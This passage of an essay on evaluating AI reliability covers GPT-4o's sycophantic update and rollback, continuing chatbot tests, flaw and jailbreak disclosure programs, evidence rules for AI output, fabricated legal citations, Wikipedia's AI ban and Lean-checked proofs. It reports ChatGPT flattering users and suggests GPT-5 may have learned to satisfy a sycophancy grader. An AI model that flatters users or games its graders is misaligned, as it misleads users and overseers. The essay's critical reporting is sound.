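The update then went through the usual tests.

| Test before release | What it measured | Result |
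|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide | Did not block the release |
| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Conversations with expert testers | Whether the model behaved as intended | Some testers felt it was slightly off |

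None of these tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had published principles against it and staff had discussed the risk. The user trial was especially unsuitable for detecting it, because it measured whether people liked the answers, so flattery would count as a success.

The model had good metrics, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it and later said this was "the wrong call". A company can't hold back every update that strikes somebody as odd, but OpenAI could have measured what made the testers uneasy. For example, the testers could have written 200 messages in which a user states a false belief, and counted how often the old and new versions agreed with the user.

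The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon posted many examples of ChatGPT's flattery on social media. Sharon Goldman (2025) recalls in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that it called her ideas for an outline "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It rewrote ChatGPT's hidden instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

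A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he said were the instructions from before and after the change. The earlier ones told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the later ones told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who also blamed the original instructions. Those instructions were probably only part of the cause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that a model instructed not to flatter might learn to avoid only obvious flattery.

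Users exposed this fault within days because it was common, funny and easy to recognize. They would be much slower to expose a wrong ballot deadline, because few people ask about ballot deadlines, most of those who ask don't know the right answer, and people are unlikely to share a screenshot of a plausible date.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even without exact measurements. It also said it would add a sycophancy test, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It gave no maximum rate for any of these faults.

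The sycophancy test appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In a random sample of responses to real users, sycophancy was 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the grader. GPT-5.4-Mini's *MedPRESS* results show that sycophancy persisted in later models.

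### A continuing test program

Suppose a state election office wants to know whether popular chatbots keep giving voters correct answers about its rules. It could ask each chatbot the same 1,000 questions every week, with the same wording and settings. A change in the score is then more likely to come from the chatbot than from the test. But the office has to update the answer key when the rules change. If the legislature changes a deadline and the office forgets to update the key, a chatbot that has learned the new rule will seem to have got worse.

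Because the fixed questions may leak, the office should also add perhaps 200 new questions of similar difficulty each month. If scores rise on the old questions but not on the new ones, the chatbot has probably memorized answers. A question set can also become too easy. By August 2025, OpenAI's models did so well on the company's standard test of forbidden requests that the test no longer revealed small changes, and the company planned to stop publishing it.

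OpenAI built harder tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. These are good for measuring progress, but OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Testers need a random sample of real questions to estimate the error rate in ordinary use, and the company that runs the chatbot has the best supply. OpenAI has tested models by replaying past ChatGPT conversations with them, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. An election office has no access to those conversations, but it can sample questions from its own phone line and website.

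The office should rerun its full set of questions after each announced update and each change in the law. To catch unannounced changes, it could also ask each chatbot 50 of these questions every day, and rerun the full set early if the number of errors jumps.

### Telling a real decline from noise

If a chatbot got 50 of the 1,000 fixed questions wrong last week and 65 wrong this week, some or all of that difference could be random. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used to compare decisions about job candidates, can help assess this by pairing each question's results from the two weeks.

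| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Right last week, wrong this week | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong last week, right this week | 5 | 45 |
| Net increase in errors | 15 | 15 |
| Test value | (15 − 1)² ÷ 25 ≈ 7.8 | (15 − 1)² ÷ 105 ≈ 1.9 |

Only Chatbot A's value is above 3.8, the one-in-twenty threshold. That chatbot's answers are mostly stable, and nearly all the changes were for the worse, so it has probably declined. The office should read the 20 new errors, which may all concern the same rule. Chatbot B's answers change so much from week to week that 15 extra errors could easily be luck.

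That doesn't prove that Chatbot B is as good as before. The office could ask it each question five times and compare the averages, which would make a small decline easier to detect.

OpenAI made similar judgments about GPT-5's main model, which scored lower than GPT-4o on several kinds of forbidden content. It attributed three of the declines to "natural noise" but accepted that two others, including one for threatening hate speech, were statistically significant. It released the model anyway and promised improvements. Someone still has to judge whether a decline matters after a statistical test has shown that it is real.

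### How uninvited outsiders report flaws

Tests find only the kinds of error that their questions cover, and users find the rest by accident. Longpre says that people who find a flaw usually tell nobody, email one company, or post it on social media.

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarize a better system designed by 34 experts in AI, law, security and policy. It starts with a standard report that names the AI system, gives the time, describes the flaw and the policy it violates, and explains how to reproduce it. The report should also include how often the flaw appears. For example, a report on the Arizona deadline might note that a model answered "five business days" in 14 of 20 tries, and link to the current law.

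Most of the models the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested made this mistake at least once, so telling one company would leave most of the problem unfixed. Longpre and Appel therefore want a coordination center that sends each report to every affected company.

They also want to adapt some practices from software security. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company and allows a limited time for a fix before publishing. The delay makes sense for a trick that gets weapons advice out of a chatbot, since early publication would help attackers, but it makes much less sense when a chatbot gives voters a wrong deadline, since publishing immediately would warn them without helping anyone do harm.

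Bounty programs pay people for the flaws they find. Google paid $12 million in one year for flaws in its software, according to Longpre. Incident databases collect cases from many systems, which helps researchers notice patterns. Researchers can't calculate an error rate from them, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported or how many answers were fine.

A legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to take action against researchers who follow its rules. Researchers have reason to want one because a company's terms of service, read broadly, may forbid "automatic data collection", which most large audits need. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of seven leading developers offered full protection, and that companies often suspended researchers who reported flaws. The promise lapses if there is evidence that someone broke the rules, so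 a safe harbor needn't protect people who steal data and call it research.

### What companies and laws had adopted by late 2026

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a free tool that produces the standard report. It requires answers to only six questions and prepares one report for many recipients, whereas filing a dozen separate reports could take a day or more. When the tool came out in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. One of its routes leads to the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws since 1988. Carnegie Mellon University, which hosts the center, says its experts will review the reports and arrange disclosure where warranted.

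OpenAI has gone further than most companies in paying for reports of flaws. In March 2026, it opened a bounty for safety flaws that aren't ordinary security holes, such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). It may also reward other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific fix, but it decides these case by case. An answer that gives the wrong ballot deadline might qualify. A separate private program pays up to $50,000 for a general method of defeating the safeguards against biological weapons (OpenAI, 2026).

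Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, surveyed the channels for reporting jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete one. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both companies required nondisclosure agreements that can bar the finder from discussing the flaw even after the company fixes it. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks pays nothing, but anyone can submit without such an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

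Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks and problems with a model's content from their disclosure programs. Google argues that such problems need long-term work and points users to the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the thumbs-down button, they got no acknowledgment and had no way to track their report. Barton-Cooper once emailed SpaceXAI evidence that its model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

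Both researchers test safeguards themselves, so they would benefit from better terms, but anyone can read the rules they quote. People who find ordinary factual errors are worse off than the researchers' survey suggests. A voter who spots a wrong deadline usually has no better way to report it than a thumbs-down button, and thumbs-down data helped cause the GPT-4o problem.

Legal protection for researchers is also patchy. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, so HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs, published a standard safe harbor in January 2026. According to HackerOne, companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers, to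 waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. The safe harbor covers only the adopting company's own systems.

Existing laws mostly require companies to report serious events. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report security flaws and incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days, as *Policy Pulse* (2026) summarizes. The EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law also require some developers to report serious incidents. An AI answer that gives a wrong deadline wouldn't ordinarily count under any of the three laws. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, notes that the flaw-reporting proposal calls for governments to require safe harbors and, when buying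 AI systems, to favor those that outsiders have tested.

### The legal case for continuing evaluation

Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that US federal law already supports evaluating a system throughout its life, not just before an agency adopts it. Government buyers may therefore not need new laws to test the systems they use.

The argument for testing after release begins with gaps in the usual methods. Benchmarking and red-teaming mostly happen before release. Audits happen later, but only occasionally, so a system can deteriorate between them. These methods also lack a control group, so they can't establish whether a system improved the service that an agency bought it to improve.

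Ho and colleagues then point to laws that weren't written for AI. A 1993 law requires federal agencies to set goals and measure their performance. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan studies of important programs. Purchasing rules let agencies test what they buy, and the rules also require sellers to keep evidence of its quality. White House memos from 2025 add specific duties for AI, including monitoring after deployment. From these requirements, Ho and colleagues derive three levels of scrutiny: performance measures for every AI project, continuing quality checks written into contracts with sellers, and randomized trials for the projects with the highest stakes.

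One trial tested an AI assistant for staff who handled unemployment benefits in Colorado. The staff liked it, and results looked better than in the past, but the trial didn't find the time savings its designers expected. OpenAI took users' approval as a sign of quality in its trial of GPT-4o, a weakness the Colorado trial avoided.

A seller can forbid testing by contract. Ho and colleagues describe an AI company that offered a law school a license banning any "test or review" of the product. The school got the restriction removed at the last minute. Ho and colleagues want lawmakers to make such clauses unenforceable in government contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety. That seems clearly right, because an agency that can't test a system has no good way to find out that the system's answers have become wrong.

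The argument is weakest on how agencies have used these laws so far. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI uses that affected people's rights in 2024, but its evaluation plan for 2025 didn't mention AI. It also reported beating every target for a system that picks out suspicious travelers and cargo, though none of the targets concerned accuracy or false alarms. Ho and colleagues accept that agencies can end up evaluating for show, but argue that the laws provide a framework whose results depend on specific measures, independent access and real consequences for failure. A new administration can also withdraw the memos.

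None of these duties covers a voter who uses ChatGPT at home. But a state that buys a chatbot for its election website could copy the contract terms, including the right to test it every week and publish the results.

### Cost, privacy and alert fatigue

Continuing tests cost money that many agencies don't have. The US Treasury has more than 100,000 staff and fewer than five full-time evaluators. Ho and colleagues suggest making sellers pay for quality checks, preferably by independent testers. An office can also reduce the work by using a grader model. If a person needed two minutes to check each answer, checking 1,000 a week would take about 33 hours. If the model marked them all, a person could check just the 25 whose result changed and a random 50 of the others, which would take two and a half hours.

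Sampling real conversations raises a privacy problem, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Before its replay tests, OpenAI automatically removed identifying information, and it used only conversations from users who allow this. This helps, but automatic removal can miss details that identify someone, and people who refuse may ask different questions from those who agree. The election office can avoid most of these problems by writing new questions on the topics people raise, without keeping their messages.

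Frequent testing also produces false alarms, and staff who see too many will start to ignore them. If the office tests seven chatbots in two languages every week, it makes 728 comparisons a year. At the one-in-twenty threshold, chance alone would set off about 36 alarms. A much stricter threshold would remove nearly all of them but would also have missed the decline in Chatbot A. It would be better to repeat each suspicious test the same day and alert staff only if the second result also crosses the threshold. That would leave about two false alarms a year, few enough for someone to investigate each one.

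## When courts, Wikipedia and mathematicians accept AI output

Some institutions have to decide for other people how far to rely on AI output. Judges rule on whether a jury may hear what an AI system concluded, and American judges usually want evidence that the system is reliable. Wikipedia's editors decide whether machine-written text may stay in an article, and they mostly keep it out, whatever its quality. Mathematicians decide whether a machine-written proof counts. They can have a program check the proof, so the reliability of the system that wrote it hardly matters.

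### The test for experts, and a way around it

Ordinary witnesses in US federal courts mostly testify about what they saw or heard. Experts may also give opinions, because they know things that jurors don't. For the same reason, jurors may not notice when an expert is wrong, so Federal Rule of Evidence 702 makes the judge check first. The side that calls the expert must show that the testimony, more likely than not:

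- will help the jury,
- rests on sufficient facts or data,
- comes from reliable principles and methods, and
- applies them reliably to the case.

This works reasonably well when an expert uses AI, because the other side can question the expert about it. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who later regretted using ChatGPT to help with his report.

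The gap appears when no party offers an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who only "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. That witness gives no expert opinion, so Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply. In Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

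The rule against hearsay would normally keep an officer from repeating in court what a neighbor had concluded, but it covers only statements by people.

### Rule 707 as first published

Judge Jesse Furman's committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would have counted as expert testimony. It exempted simple instruments such as thermometers. The law firm Proskauer repeats the committee's example, in which an AI report in a malpractice case concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis. Under the rule, whoever offered the report would have to defend the software's methods, just as a radiologist who testified to the same conclusion would have to defend her own.

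Of the 59 written comments that arrived by the deadline, 3 supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American Association for Justice feared it would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. The Justice Department thought the rule addressed a problem that hadn't arisen. Federal public defenders replied that they were already seeing such evidence. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI outputs often work like expert testimony.

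Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Critics commonly worried that a rule about AI evidence offered without an expert would look like permission to do without one. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right about the law, but the critics could still be right that the rule would encourage the practice, since some lawyers might not think of offering AI evidence this way until a rule set out how.

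### The redraft of May 2026

After reading the comments, the committee settled on a new working draft.

| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | "Machine-generated" evidence | Products of "artificial intelligence" |
| Exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that courts already accept without proof |
| Expert to establish reliability | Not required | Ordinarily required, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
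| Notice to the other side | Not in the rule's text | Required |

The new exemption would cover, for example, distances from Google Maps, which courts already accept. The new wording also separates copying from analysis more clearly. Software that only copies the messages from a suspect's phone would probably fall outside the rule, but a program that identifies the suspect's key contacts from those messages would fall within it.

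Much of the draft's explanatory note concerns outside testing. It says judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether those evaluators and the opposing side can get access to it. A license that forbids any "test or review", like the one an AI company offered a law school, would therefore count against the product's output in court.

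Once the judge has admitted the output, the expert needn't appear before the jury, so jurors might hear an AI system's conclusion with nobody to cross-examine. The note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. This is sensible advice, but jurors may find it hard to follow, since Shaw and Nave's participants mostly couldn't break that habit even when they were paid for correct answers.

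### Whether a validation test could replace an expert

The committee considered three versions of the redraft. The strictest required an expert both to establish reliability and to testify at trial. Another required an expert only to establish reliability. The committee preferred the most flexible version, which allows for "convincing validation tests" and objective studies showing a low error rate.

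The argument for accepting test results without expert testimony is that an expert may have little to add. Often nobody can explain how a model reached an answer, and the expert's best evidence is then the test results, which the judge could read without her. Experts are also expensive, and Proskauer reports the concern that requiring them would favor litigants with money.

But even an accurate test result can mislead a judge who doesn't know how the police used the system. Suppose an independent test finds that a facial recognition system wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. If the police found a suspect by searching 500,000 photographs, the system would be expected to match about 50 innocent people as well. The match is therefore much weaker evidence against him than a judge might assume from the error rate for a single comparison. An expert would explain this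 to a judge who might not learn it from a printed validation report.

An expert could also say whether a test done elsewhere applies to the case, since results can vary from place to place, as they did with Epic's sepsis model.

The committee's compromise therefore seems about right. Courts should rely mostly on a good test, with someone qualified to explain whether the test fits the case. Roth reads the draft as letting that person submit a written statement instead of testifying every time, which would reduce the cost.

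Others wanted a different kind of rule. One witness quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) wanted standards written for machines, and objected to making readers translate the vocabulary of human experts "into the world of machines, models and algorithms". But the same output would then face different standards depending on whether an expert relied on it.

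Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The officer then couldn't repeat ChatGPT's conclusion unless it fitted one of the rule's exceptions. Furman's report doubts that hearsay law suits machines, because the law's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This objection isn't decisive, since many existing exceptions admit statements by people who never come to court. A harder problem is that those exceptions may not suit AI. Courts admit some statements because a person would have had little reason to lie, but a chatbot can make mistakes without any reason to lie.

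### Where the rule stood in late 2026

In May, the committee decided not to publish the redraft until it had heard from technical experts and practicing lawyers. It scheduled a meeting in Boston for October 15, according to a notice copied by Govly (2026). LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the planned symposium, which was to consider whether the draft rules were needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

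The gap therefore remains, and even a draft federal rule published in the summer of 2027 would be unlikely to take effect before December 2029. The Justice Department argues that trial judges can already demand an expert under their general powers. They can, but a defendant's protection then depends on whether his judge is careful enough to do so. Ontario is going ahead with its own rules on AI-generated evidence. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the text was due in November.

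Rule 707 would apply only when a party admits that its evidence came from AI. The committee has a separate draft rule for suspected deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings, images or documents presented as real. Under that draft, the challenger would first have to produce some evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely authentic than not. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced such a challenge. That may be because deepfakes are still rare in court, or because convincing ones go unchallenged.

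### Invented cases in court filings

AI output also reaches judges through arguments in documents that lawyers and litigants file. Courts hold the person who filed such a document responsible for it, rather than examining the tool's reliability.

In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge penalized two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI. Most involve people representing themselves. The figure comes from a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, whom Robert (2026) profiles in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

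Counts for Britain depend on which cases are included. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026 alone, including some with other AI problems, such as machine-written witness statements. As with incident databases, neither count gives an error rate.

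Professionals make these mistakes too. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. A Guardian report, quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), describes a senior crown prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The reference apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, so the prosecutor may not have intended to use AI.

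A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim's statement that would "achieve the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. Checking citations wouldn't have caught the problem. A witness statement is supposed to be the witness's own account, so one written by AI can mislead the court even if every fact in it is true.

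Invented cases should be among the easiest AI errors to catch, since anyone can look a case up. The Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, builds free tools that check AI's legal work against court records. But confirming that a case exists doesn't show that it supports the argument. Hicks also warns of arguments that subtly hurt the client, and these can rest entirely on real cases.

Holding the filer responsible lets lawyers benefit from AI while giving them a strong reason to check its output. It works less well for people who represent themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. They have no professional license to lose and may not know how to check a legal argument. The other side may then have to pay its lawyers to search for cases that don't exist.

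### Wikipedia's prohibition

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check that the material in an article comes from a reliable published source. Editors don't need credentials, so an anonymous editor can add Arizona's deadline for fixing a ballot signature if she cites the law or the election office. A chatbot's answer wouldn't be an acceptable source, partly because another reader who asked the same question might get a different answer.

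On March 20, 2026, volunteer editors of English Wikipedia decided that it matters who or what writes a sentence, even when the sentence has a footnote. Their new policy, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, if they review the changes and the model adds no content. They may also use one to help translate articles from other language editions, if they know both languages well enough to check the result. Reports disagree about the exact vote, but support was overwhelming.

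The policy's stated reason is that text from language models often violates Wikipedia's core content policies. The burden on volunteers mattered too. One editor told 404 Media that reports about language models were increasing and that "editors were being overwhelmed". A model can write an article with 30 citations in a minute or so. If a volunteer needs five minutes per citation to check whether the source supports the sentence, reviewing the article takes two and a half hours. Volunteers can't safely skip this check, because Oumi's audit of Google's summaries found that many correct answers come with links that don't fully support them.

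The prohibition may help people who never edit Wikipedia, because chatbots are trained on it and often cite it. If a chatbot's mistake got into an article and other chatbots repeated it, they would seem to confirm one another, like the followers of Goldman's guru.

The policy is open to reasonable objections. Wikipedia could judge each article by its sources, as it always has, and a rule about how text was produced will sometimes exclude accurate, well-supported writing. Models are also improving quickly, so the policy's claim about how often their output breaks Wikipedia's rules may go out of date. The policy is also difficult to enforce because nobody can reliably identify machine-written text that a person has tidied up, so careless editors may hide their use of AI while honest ones comply.

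Wikipedia's ban on machine-written articles still seems justified while checking takes so much longer than writing. It lets volunteers remove an obviously machine-written article without first proving that each sentence is wrong. The ban would be much harder to justify if a tool could reliably check whether a source supports a sentence.

### An encyclopedia written by AI

Elon Musk's AI company took the opposite approach when it launched Grokipedia in October 2025. Its language model, Grok, writes the articles. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the text.

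*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), a study from Cornell Tech, compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia. Much of Grokipedia's content was highly derivative of Wikipedia's, though its articles were much longer. The citations differed far more, and Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable or have blacklisted. It had dozens of citations to sites such as Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Infowars, which is known for conspiracy theories. Articles about elected officials and controversial topics differed most from their Wikipedia versions.

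Wikipedia's own ratings aren't a neutral standard for judging a rival, especially one whose founder accuses Wikipedia of political bias. But Triedman and Mantzarlis got a similar result using ratings by outside scholars. Citing a bad site can also be appropriate, for example in an article about that site. Their analysis covers Grokipedia shortly after launch, and the articles may have changed a good deal since.

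An AI-written encyclopedia can cover subjects that no volunteer wants to write about, and it could update thousands of articles on the day a law changes. It might also avoid some of the biases of the fairly small group who do most of Wikipedia's editing. However, one model's tendencies can affect every article at once, whereas Wikipedia's editors often disagree and correct one another in public. A reader who wants to rely on Grokipedia without opening its sources needs an outside audit of its accuracy. Counting its citations can't establish accuracy, because a bad source may be right about a particular fact and a model can misstate a good one.

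### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians can deal with an unreliable author much better because they can use a proof assistant, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from what came before. Lean is a widely used one. The author, human or AI, writes both the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language, where a step can't be justified with "clearly" or "it is easy to see".

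Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. By definition, a number *n* is even if there is a whole number *k* such that *n* = *k* + *k*.
2. Suppose *a* and *b* are even. Then there are whole numbers *r* and *s* such that *a* = *r* + *r* and *b* = *s* + *s*.
3. To show that *a* + *b* is even, the author must supply a suitable *k*. She supplies *r* + *s*.
4. She must then show that *a* + *b* = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*), using rules for regrouping and reordering sums that Lean has already checked.

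A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. If an AI system supplied *r* × *s* in step 3, it couldn't complete step 4, and the kernel would reject the proof. The check doesn't depend on how confident the system was, how it found the proof, or how many times it failed first. The kernel is also tiny compared with a language model, and programmers have written separate checkers that can recheck the same proof.

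The kernel's check is a far stronger guarantee than an accuracy test. Even 3,000 test answers without an error leave open an error rate of 1 in 1,000. The kernel checks the proof in question, so the author's record on other proofs is irrelevant.

People still have to check that the formal theorem matches what they meant. For example, when Lean subtracts one natural number from another, the result never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A theorem about differences could therefore be true in Lean but false in the sense its author intended. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no such primes.

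A reader should also check for unproved assumptions. Lean lets authors mark a gap in a proof with a placeholder, or add new axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. This check is quick because Lean can report any gaps or added axioms that a theorem depends on. Reading the theorem's statement and definitions takes longer, especially if the AI system that wrote the proof also wrote them. But they are usually much shorter than the proof, which might run to thousands of lines.

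### Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results that an internal Claude model had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and cryptographers use lattices with hundreds of dimensions to build codes that should withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The proof assistant Lean has checked the proofs.

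That check let mathematicians turn almost immediately to what the results meant. Without it, they might have spent months looking for a mistake in work by an AI that can write a false proof as fluently as a true one.

The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, a term that describes how quickly the number of steps grows with the problem's size, *n*. When *n* is 1,024, an algorithm that takes 2^*n* steps needs 2^1024 of them. One that takes *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps, a typical quasi-polynomial rate, needs 2^100, which is far fewer but still far too many to carry out.

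So a theorem like this can be true and important without immediately endangering anyone's messages. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack doesn't break the two US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but it expects the attack to improve. Lean couldn't have established either conclusion, because the first requires comparing the theorem with systems in use and the second is a forecast.

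Machine checking also has drawbacks. Someone has to translate a field's definitions into formal language before Lean can check its proofs, and some fields have few of these definitions ready. A checked proof may also not help readers understand why the theorem is true, which is Hila's worry about the student who copies a correct proof from a chatbot. Still, being certain that a theorem is true gives mathematicians a firm starting point for finding out why.

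### Why most facts have no such checker

Lean could check part of the answer about Arizona's ballot deadline. It could prove that the deadline is November 8 if Election Day is November 3 and voters have five calendar days, or November 10 if they have five business days. Both proofs would be valid, but a voter who relied on the second would miss the deadline and lose her vote.

The mistake is in the premise, and no rule of logic can show which premise is true. The Arizona legislature set the number of days voters have, and it can change that number. Most facts that people ask chatbots about also can't be established by logic alone. Whether a dose of acetaminophen is safe depends on how human bodies react to it, and whether a ceasefire has held depends on what happened last night. Many questions are also hard to state exactly. Before anyone could prove a claim about a "trade war", they would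 need a formal definition of the term, and choosing one would settle most of the argument.

Programs can partly check some claims, such as by confirming that a court case exists, that a quotation appears on the cited page, or that the figures in a budget add up. Developers could build more of these checks into chatbots, which would leave users with fewer things to check themselves. But the voter still needs the election office, or someone who has recently compared the chatbot's answer with the office's, to confirm the number of days in the current law.
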